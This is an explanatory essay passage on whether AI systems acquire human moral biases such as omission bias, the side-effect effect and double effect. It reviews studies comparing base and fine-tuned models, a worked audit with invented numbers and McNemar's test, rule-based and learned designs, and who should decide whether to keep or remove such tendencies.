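### Does fine-tuning create the biases?

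Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a version fine-tuned for use as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot had strong omission and yes/no biases, but the base model and Centaur did not.

Centaur is a more useful comparison than a base model, which may be bad at answering questions, and that could hide a bias. Centaur had learned to answer experimenters' questions and still lacked the two biases, so fine-tuning doesn't produce them automatically. Whether it does depends on what the training rewards.

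Maier blames the attempt to make the model match what its developer and users considered good behaviour. This seems plausible, because a rater who sees one answer at a time may reasonably prefer the cautious one without noticing that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question. Her rating then rewards caution but makes the model less consistent across conversations.

#### The side-effect effect in open models

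*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) looked for the side-effect effect in models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. It used 80 short stories like Knobe's, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies but not caring. The models rated how intentionally he caused the deaths on a scale from 0 to 10.

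The table shows how much higher the ratings were for harmful side effects than for helpful ones. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.51 | 3.83 |
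| Gemma, 27 billion | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of these stories, and the gap in their ratings was 3.15. Fine-tuning increased the models' effect from almost nothing to between half and nearly twice the human effect.

People rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, with averages of 7.62 and 4.47. The fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar gap, but its ratings were higher, at 9.92 and 6.09, so it treated even helpful side effects as fairly intentional.

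Raimondi and colleagues then tried to locate the effect inside the models. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers ran the same story through the base and fine-tuned versions of a model, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the base model's, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers process the result. They repeated this for every layer. At the most effective layer, this swap reduced the gap to 0.00 in the Llama and Mistral models and to 0.03 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

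They conclude that the bias is located in particular layers, mostly from the middle of the model onwards, and that replacing the activations at one layer can remove it. The first conclusion seems too strong, because replacing a layer's activations also discards everything the fine-tuned model computed in the layers before it. The experiment does show that the later fine-tuned layers don't recreate the gap when they start from the base model's activations.

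The gap could also disappear because the altered model rates all the stories alike. A good check would be whether it still rates deliberate harm as more intentional than accidental harm. The researchers did test general abilities, and average scores on four standard benchmarks barely changed, but some individual scores changed more. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers repeat common falsehoods, fell from 56% to 46%.

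#### Had the base models learned it already?

The figures for base models may be low because these models didn't learn the side-effect effect from text, or because they learned it but don't show it when asked for a number. The base version of the 8-billion Llama gave harmful side effects an average rating of 5.59 and helpful ones 5.35. One might expect ratings so close to the middle of the scale from a model whose ratings depended little on the stories, and such a model would have a small gap whatever it had learned.

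Raimondi and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that human text contains the asymmetry, that a base model learns a weak form of it, and that fine-tuning strengthens it by encouraging consistent evaluations.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, by Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), gives this some support because it examines models' activations rather than their answers. The study covers 14 base and instruction-tuned models and five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, the researchers took the average activations for stories about it and subtracted the average for other stories, which gave a direction inside the model. They then tested whether, for example, online posts that people had labelled as about loyalty lay further along the loyalty direction than other posts. Yu and colleagues conclude that this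 moral structure emerges when a model learns to predict text, and that later training changes parts of it.

So base models learn a good deal about morality from text. But a model could perfectly sort posts by moral topics such as loyalty without having any of the biases discussed here, like the tendency to judge harmful side effects as intentional.

Models probably learn these biases from text, and feedback then determines how strongly the biases appear in their answers. The evidence for this is stronger for omission bias and the side-effect effect than for the double-effect pattern, because none of these comparisons between base and fine-tuned models used matched cases of means and side effects. If text alone is enough to produce the double-effect pattern, a base model should assign a slightly higher probability to words of condemnation after the means version of the boat story than after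 the side-effect version. Those probabilities can be measured without asking the base model for a rating.

### Systems that learn from images

A system trained on images could acquire biases from how events look, not just from what people write about them. A network like Lauer's MoralNet, which learned to predict moral ratings from pictures, can use any visual cue that helps, such as raised fists. Its ratings could match people's even if it didn't represent who was harming whom or why.

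To find out which visual features matter to such a system, researchers would need pairs of images or films that differ only in contact, force, viewpoint or playback speed.

A researcher could show a system that accepts both images and text the silent film of the boat, once with each of the two explanations, so that any difference between the answers must come from the text. She could then keep the text fixed and change the film, for example by having the pilot shove the passenger overboard. If changing the film had a much larger effect than changing the text, the system would be relying on visible features that often accompany harm as a means.

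The effect of playback speed can be hard to interpret when an AI system receives a film as a series of still frames, because slowing the film down can give the system more frames of the violent moment. A harsher verdict might then come from the extra frames rather than from anything like the human impression that the attacker had longer to think.

These tests would show what the system responds to, but not whether people get their biases from vision. A text-only model can't show that either, for the same reason.

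### Does matching people's answers show a shared mechanism?

Some psychologists have suggested using language models in place of human participants, because the two often give very similar answers. In one study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. If the models worked as people do, we could learn about human psychology directly from the models' biases.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that they don't. Their explanation is that a model extends what it has learned to text with similar wording, while people respond to similar meaning. To test this, they took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning was quite different. They gave the original or the reworded versions to 374 people and both versions to four models. Ratings ran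 from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Here are three of the changes:

| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps for *stray cats* → for *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

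Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Centaur, which developers trained to predict human behaviour in experiments, did no better than the Llama model it came from.

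The models tested were small or old by current standards, and newer ones may be better at detecting changes in wording. Some of the reworded sentences also look like misprints, and people seem to have mentally corrected a few of them. For example, they gave a favourable rating of 1.76 to someone who helped a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection". Still, for any model, agreement with people on well-known scenarios is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because its training data may have included those scenarios or very similar ones.

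Switch and Footbridge are among the best-known scenarios. A model that relied on wording could easily give different answers to them, because one story is about a lever and the other is about a shove. It might give the same answer to the two boat cases, which are worded almost identically. GPT-4o's answers to the trolley cases would look the same whether it had learned a rule about harm as a means or had learned that stories about pushing people off bridges tend to end in condemnation.

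Joe's two cases on the narrow footbridge could help show whether a model follows the wording of a case or represents Joe's plan. The man falls in both cases, but Joe needs to push him aside in only one. A model that represents the plan should respond to that difference, while one that follows wording should respond to both cases in much the same way because both mention the bridge and the fall.

#### Reacting to the same changes

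Testing whether models and people change their verdicts for the same reasons is better than comparing their average ratings. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this with 22 models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, such as by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then added one of three kinds of context, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of the agent's family.

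All three additions made nearly every model more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict to begin with moved about as much as the others. Turning on reasoning made little difference.

The additions affected people too. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, family ties had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). On most models, though, explicit benefits had the largest effect.

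Models whose original verdicts agreed with people's didn't reliably share people's reactions to the changes. GPT-4o-mini matched the human verdict in 65% of the unchanged dilemmas, while OpenHermes, a small open model, did so in only 35%. Yet OpenHermes followed the human pattern of shifts more closely when the researchers added benefits (a correlation of 0.52, against 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini) or suffering (0.61 against 0.50). With at most 20 dilemmas, correlations below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain. The broader finding is more secure, and it counts against certifying a model by comparing its verdicts with survey responses.

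The way a question is presented can make even comparisons of verdicts unreliable. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral answers. They argue that earlier conclusions about how closely models agree with people are invalid because the way researchers presented the options distorted the results. Sauter and Schirmer avoided much of this problem by averaging over three forms of each question and both orders of the answers.

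A model's answers may also be a poor guide to how it acts. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites several studies that found that the values models state differ from the values their actions express. A model that condemns using harm as a means when asked might still choose a plan that does so when it is booking ambulances or controlling a crane, because it has not been asked for a moral judgement.

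## How should a designer predict, test for and handle such biases?

Suppose an AI system that advises rescue crews approves of accelerating more often in the side-effect version of the boat case than in the means version. It might have picked up this tendency from films of rescues, from working out what the pilot's plan requires, from rewards for particular actions, or from people who rated its advice. The right test and remedy depend on the source.

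| Source of the bias | Systems that should acquire it | Test that would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual input | Systems that learn from images or film together with human verdicts | Keep the text fixed and vary contact, camera angle or playback speed | Change the input, for example by fixing the playback speed or adding a second camera |
| Inference about intentions | Systems that represent plans, including language models and planning software | Keep the events fixed and change only what the plan needs; also ask what the agent wants | Correct the description of the event if it is wrong; if it is right, decide the moral question openly |
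| Learned action values | Systems that learn from rewards for actions, such as robots | Keep the action and remove the harm, or produce the same harm by a different action | Retrain with examples in which the action has other results |
| Rater feedback | Models trained on people's ratings | Compare the model before and after this training, and ask each question both ways round | Retrain with raters who see matched cases side by side; if they still disagree, decide openly |

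A text-only model can learn even a visual bias from what people write, so a designer would learn less about where a bias comes from by finding it in such a model than by finding it absent.

If a robot's trainers penalise it for every collision with a person, it may learn to assign a low value to pushing people. It may then refuse to push someone out of the way of a falling shelf, because no push has ever earned it a reward. To test for this, the designer could replace the person with a foam dummy in a simulation. If the robot can tell the two apart and still avoids the push, it is responding to the action more than to the harm.

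A bias may have several sources at once, and it makes sense to look for factual mistakes first. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the street. LaCroix (2022) reports in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that the software apparently kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and something else, and that it made no allowance for jaywalkers. Better moral principles wouldn't have helped, because the software couldn't tell whether she was a person.

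### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose the designer of the rescue system writes 200 minimal pairs like the two boat cases and asks it whether each action is permissible. The system gives these answers:

| | Approves of the means version | Rejects the means version |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of the side-effect version | 90 pairs | 40 pairs |
| Rejects the side-effect version | 12 pairs | 58 pairs |

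It approves of 130 side-effect versions (65%) and 102 means versions (51%), a gap of 14 percentage points. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the designer can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 52 pairs with different verdicts. If the system had no tendency either way, these should divide roughly evenly, with about 26 on each side. The statistic is:

(40 − 12)² / (40 + 12) = 784 / 52 ≈ 15.1

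Chance alone would produce a value this high only about once in 10,000 audits.

The statistic is a poor measure of the size of the bias, because it leaves out the 148 pairs with matching verdicts. If the designer had tested 2,000 pairs and found the same 40 and 12, the statistic would still be 15.1, but the gap would be 1.4 points instead of 14. The designer should therefore also report the gap, with its margin of error. The standard error is √(52 − 784/200) / 200, about 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 21 points.

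This calculation treats the 200 pairs as independent. If they are really 20 stories with ten wordings each, the uncertainty is probably greater.

Asking each question only once also makes an audit unreliable. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers to each version of their dilemmas, repeating every combination of wording and answer order ten times. A designer who does the same can compare the share of approving answers in each version and detect changes that a count of majority verdicts would miss, such as a drop from 90% to 60%.

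#### Finding out where the gap comes from

The designer now knows that the system treats the two versions differently, but not why. Repeating the audit with certain changes can narrow down the explanations.

The designer could first change the wording. The means version of the boat story mentions the passenger's weight, which might by itself make the system more likely to reject the rescue. She could mention his weight in both versions, adding to the side-effect version that the boat has power to spare. She could also change a few words so that the anchor, rather than the passenger, is holding the boat back. This changes the plan substantially, because the rescue no longer depends on his fall.

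For a non-moral control, the designer could use harmless stories, such as the one about the seaweed that falls off a boat. The system would probably approve of every action in these stories, so she should ask it whether the pilot intended to lose the seaweed.

With a system that accepts images, she could also use the silent film of the boat, changing first the explanation and then the film.

| Repeat | Outcome | Where the bias probably lies |
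|---|---|---|
| Reworded text | The gap disappears | In the response to particular words |
| Reworded text | The gap stays near 14 points | In something the wordings share, such as the plan |
| Non-moral control | The system calls a harmless means more intentional than a harmless side effect | At least partly in the description of the event |
| Non-moral control | It draws no such distinction | In the moral evaluation, or in a habit specific to stories about harm |
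| Same film, different explanations | The gap remains | In the response to the explanation |
| Same explanation, different films | Approval falls when the film shows a shove | In the response to visible features |

The non-moral control can show that the system describes means and side effects differently, but not that this causes the difference in its moral judgements. To test that, the designer could state in the original stories that the pilot hopes the passenger will survive, and see whether the difference in moral judgements shrinks.

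The designer should also be careful when comparing gaps. If rewording reduced the gap from 14 points to 9, the 5-point change would be about as large as its standard error, assuming the two runs were independent. That is far too weak to show that the original wording contributed to the gap.

### Are dilemmas a fair test?

LaCroix argues that researchers misuse moral dilemmas when they treat them as benchmarks. His main example is the Moral Machine experiment, which collected nearly 40 million responses about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Some of the same researchers then proposed using the data to automate such decisions by a kind of vote.

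A benchmark needs correct answers, and LaCroix thinks moral dilemmas have none by design. Philosophers vary the details of a dilemma until people's intuitions change, to find which feature made the difference. When researchers score a system against survey responses, they measure how well it agrees with the average respondent, but they may describe the result as a measure of how ethical the system is. LaCroix worries that such scores could become the accepted standard for calling a commercial product ethical.

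The claim that dilemmas have no right answers is too strong, since many defenders of double effect think it really is wrong to push the man. LaCroix needs only the weaker claim that philosophers haven't established the correct moral theory. He accepts that dilemmas could validate a system if philosophers had established it.

LaCroix's objection applies to ranking systems by how often they match public opinion on trolley cases, but not to the audit, which doesn't mark answers right or wrong. The 14-point gap only describes the system, and the minimal pairs serve the purpose that LaCroix thinks dilemmas are meant for.

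Dilemmas about trolleys and sinking swimmers are unlike most systems' work, so a designer should also write pairs of cases that resemble it. In one case, a hospital scheduling system might cancel a patient's operation because a ward has to close for repairs. In the other, it might cancel the operation to free that patient's surgeon to operate on several others, and only this second plan depends on the cancellation.

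### Testing the reasons as well as the verdict

A 14-point gap doesn't show whether a system has worked out that the rescue depends on the passenger's fall or is only repeating familiar phrases. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 therefore test a model's reasoning separately from its verdicts.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, distinguish two tasks that researchers often confuse:

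- **Matching people's values.** Given a question q and a population π, the system predicts P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgements j that the population would make.
- **Applying a norm.** Given a question q and a moral theory T, the system produces a judgement j and a justification r. The justification must validly derive j from the principles of T and the morally relevant facts.

A system can predict people's moral judgements well but apply a moral principle badly, or the reverse. In the boat case, it might correctly predict that people will rate the means version slightly lower. When asked to apply the doctrine of double effect, it might then correctly answer that the doctrine forbids this version, but give the passenger's death as the reason. That justification is invalid because he dies in both versions. A valid one would have to mention that the rescue depends on his going overboard.

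Kierans and colleagues found no benchmark that met all their criteria for testing how systems apply norms. They recommend scoring a system's deliberation separately from its decision.

Many test cases also make reasoning too easy by pointing out the facts that matter. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports that language models generally did better than non-experts on standard ethical stories. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying them. An audit could do the same by putting the passenger's weight in the middle of a long report about fuel, weather and radio traffic.

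#### Scoring an argument

A designer can score moral reasoning by checking it against a list of points a good answer should cover. MoReBench, a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues (2025), has 1,000 dilemmas with scoring lists written by philosophers. An automated judge decides whether a model's answer satisfies each item.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the benchmark's results make the models look worse than they are. On a sample of 100 cases, three leading models scored between 68% and 72% when they wrote ordinary answers. When the models instead wrote scoring lists, as the philosophers had done, their lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and that rewriting these lists raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points.

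Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores were too low. But when listing considerations, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters covered 86% of the points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In ordinary answers, the Llama model scored only 54%, while Gemini scored 72%. Listing considerations therefore seems much easier than using them in an argument, as they partly acknowledge. A model could list "the plan uses the passenger's fall" and then ignore it when reaching a verdict.

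A designer can check for this by changing the fact that the system cites. If its stated reason for condemning the pilot is that the rescue depended on the passenger's fall, it should give a milder verdict in the version with the heavy anchor. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason probably had little effect on it.

Even a model that gives good moral arguments may only be reproducing the surface of moral reasoning, without having stable commitments. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses it and proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of by comparison with people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem from the same work by Haas and colleagues, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives.

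If so, the gap in the audit might come from the perspective that the prompt happened to bring out. The designer could repeat the audit after telling the system to answer as a nurse, a lawyer or an economist. A gap that appeared with only some of these instructions would be a poor guide to how the system behaves in general.

### Writing double effect in as a rule

A designer who accepts the doctrine of double effect could make the system follow it explicitly. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translated the doctrine into formal logic so that a program could check actions against it. An action passes if it meets these conditions:

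- No obligation forbids it.
- Its net benefit is greater than a threshold γ.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effects.
- No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

The condition on net benefit is:

Σ over moments y from t + 1 to H of [Σ μ(effects started, y) − Σ μ(effects ended, y)] > γ

Here t is the time of the action, H is how far ahead the program looks, and μ is how good or bad an effect is at a given moment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also wanted a condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but they left it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances.

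To decide whether a bad effect is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions a person or thing involved in that effect. If the good effect no longer follows from the remaining statements, the bad effect is a means. In simulations with two people on the main track, turning the switch passed all the formal conditions, while pushing the man failed only the one about means.

This is close to Cushman's test of imagining the victim away, and it can go wrong on the boat case in the same way, by classifying the passenger's fall as a side effect even in the means version. But if the programmer had written that the boat stays too heavy until something falls off it, the fall would count as a means, because that statement doesn't mention the passenger and the boat would remain too heavy after he was deleted. The moral verdict could depend on how the programmer worded the physics. Govindarajulu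 and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is "far from perfect".

The program also needs information about the agent's intentions. In one thought experiment, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. If a system is a black box, nobody can verify which kind it is, and asking it means relying on an honest answer. A language model's explanation of its own plan has the same weakness.

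Few researchers seem to have taken this approach. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers and listed three applied frameworks that use double effect, compared with seven that use utilitarianism. The three double-effect frameworks came from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, Berreby and colleagues (2017), and Lindner and colleagues (2019).

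An explicit rule has the advantage that people can read and argue about it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also defend theirs as a way to make machines judge as people do, but a rule that rejects any harmful means outright is much stricter than people were when they rated the boat cases. A designer who adopts it therefore needs to defend it as good ethics.

### Learning from people's verdicts

The alternative is to let the system learn from cases. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes how this might work. Perhaps 1,000 people would each describe 100 moral problems in their own words and then judge problems described by others. A program would train on 90% of the cases and try to predict people's judgements in the rest.

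The designer wouldn't have to choose a moral theory, but the program would reproduce the effects of whatever had influenced the participants, including personal force and the order of the cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that the program would need an enormous amount of data and couldn't explain its predictions in terms that people recognise as reasons.

Using a simpler model makes the predictions easier to explain but may misrepresent how people decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney. Many existing models would give each patient a score of this kind:

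score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is a feature, such as years on the waiting list, and each w is its weight. The formula assumes that each extra year or child counts as much as the one before and that the weight of one feature doesn't depend on the others.

Half of the participants reasoned in ways that don't fit this. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Some thought that time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, when patients on dialysis are at greater risk of dying. Others cared about dependents only if they were young.

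People's views also weren't always settled. Four participants changed their minds during the interview, including one who had said that working hours shouldn't matter and then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements. A model trained on their final choices would give confident and unsure decisions equal weight.

Since people often can't state the reasons for their moral judgements, there may be further influences that neither the interviews nor the models captured.

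The score would also handle double effect badly. In Greene and colleagues' reanalysis, personal force lowered ratings by 0.66 points when the harm was a means and raised them by 0.28 when it was a side effect. If a model gives force a single weight and fits the four averages equally closely, it will subtract 0.19 points for force in every case. It would be too lenient about the push and too harsh about an accidental collision, so it would copy the bias inaccurately. Adding an interaction between force and means would fix this, but the designer has to know to look for one.

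### Filtering out what people reject

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer a hybrid of rules and learning. They would first ask people which features should and shouldn't influence a decision. They would then edit the answers and test them on new participants to produce lists of relevant, irrelevant and controversial features. Finally, they would present people with cases in which relevant features conflict, and train a program to predict people's verdicts.

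The program would also correct its predictions for ignorance, confusion and bias. If people's judgements change when they learn more about the patients, the program would predict the informed judgements. If the order or wording of the cases affects their judgements, it could predict what people would say after seeing both versions.

In early surveys, the vast majority of participants rejected race, gender, religion and wealth as grounds for choosing who receives a kidney. Almost all accepted urgency and the chance of success, but they disagreed about criminal records and dependents.

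This method seems to suit influences such as physical contact, which some people disown once they notice it. But a system that never reads the word "push" may still learn to react to "footbridge", just as a postal code can reveal a patient's race. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that researchers need data on the forbidden feature to detect this indirect bias. Even with the filter, the designer must also decide whether to rate Frank's push as mildly as Evan's use of the lever, or the lever as harshly as the push.

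The hybrid is still the most promising of the three designs, because it doesn't require settling which moral theory is true before removing influences that people themselves reject. It helps less with the means/side-effect distinction, which would probably end up on the controversial list.

### Who decides about a disputed tendency?

Designers may soon be able to adjust such a tendency by degrees. Sauter and Schirmer tried this with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. They recorded its activations for dilemmas with and without an added context, such as a family tie, and averaged the differences over 106 pairs to get a direction inside the model. Pairs in which the context had made the model more willing to break a rule counted for more. They then altered the activations while the model answered 32 new dilemmas:

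new activations = old activations + α × direction

They also rescaled the result to its original size. Positive values of α made the model respond more strongly to the context, while negative values weakened the response and, at −5, reversed it. The model's scores on standard tests fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. Instructing the model to ignore or emphasise the context was usually less effective, and harder to adjust precisely.

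The same method might work for harmful means and harmful side effects, although Sauter and Schirmer didn't test that distinction and steered only one small model. A designer who tried it would need to repeat the audit at each strength of correction, because overcorrecting could make the system prefer harmful means to harmful side effects.

Being able to remove the gap isn't a reason to do so, because removing it entirely means deciding that the pilot's plan doesn't matter morally. Knowingly leaving the gap is also a moral decision, since it allows that the plan may matter. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive to context a model should be. They suggest that a legal system might need to apply rules strictly, while a personal assistant might reflect a particular set of values.

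The kidney interviews only partly support the objection that users want human-like verdicts. One participant worried about AI systems because "they don't think like me". But others hoped that AI would be free of human biases, and some suspected that they favoured patients with children because they were parents themselves. People may also expect different things from machines than from humans. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people judged a robot's choice in a dilemma differently from a human's. Copying people's verdicts on human pilots might therefore not produce the verdicts they want from a machine.

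A designer can at least publish the size of the gap, the chosen setting and the reasons for it. When the system only gives advice, it can also tell the crew that the plan works only if the passenger goes overboard, and that people disagree about whether this matters. When the system has to act without asking, someone with the authority to answer for the choice should make it in advance.

In the kidney interviews, 17 of 20 participants wanted cautious use of AI with significant human oversight. That is sensible, but the overseer may share the system's bias and approve its recommendations without noticing. Before she approves a plan, the software could show her a matched plan with the same expected deaths, in which the harm is a side effect instead of a means. She could then decide whether the difference should count.
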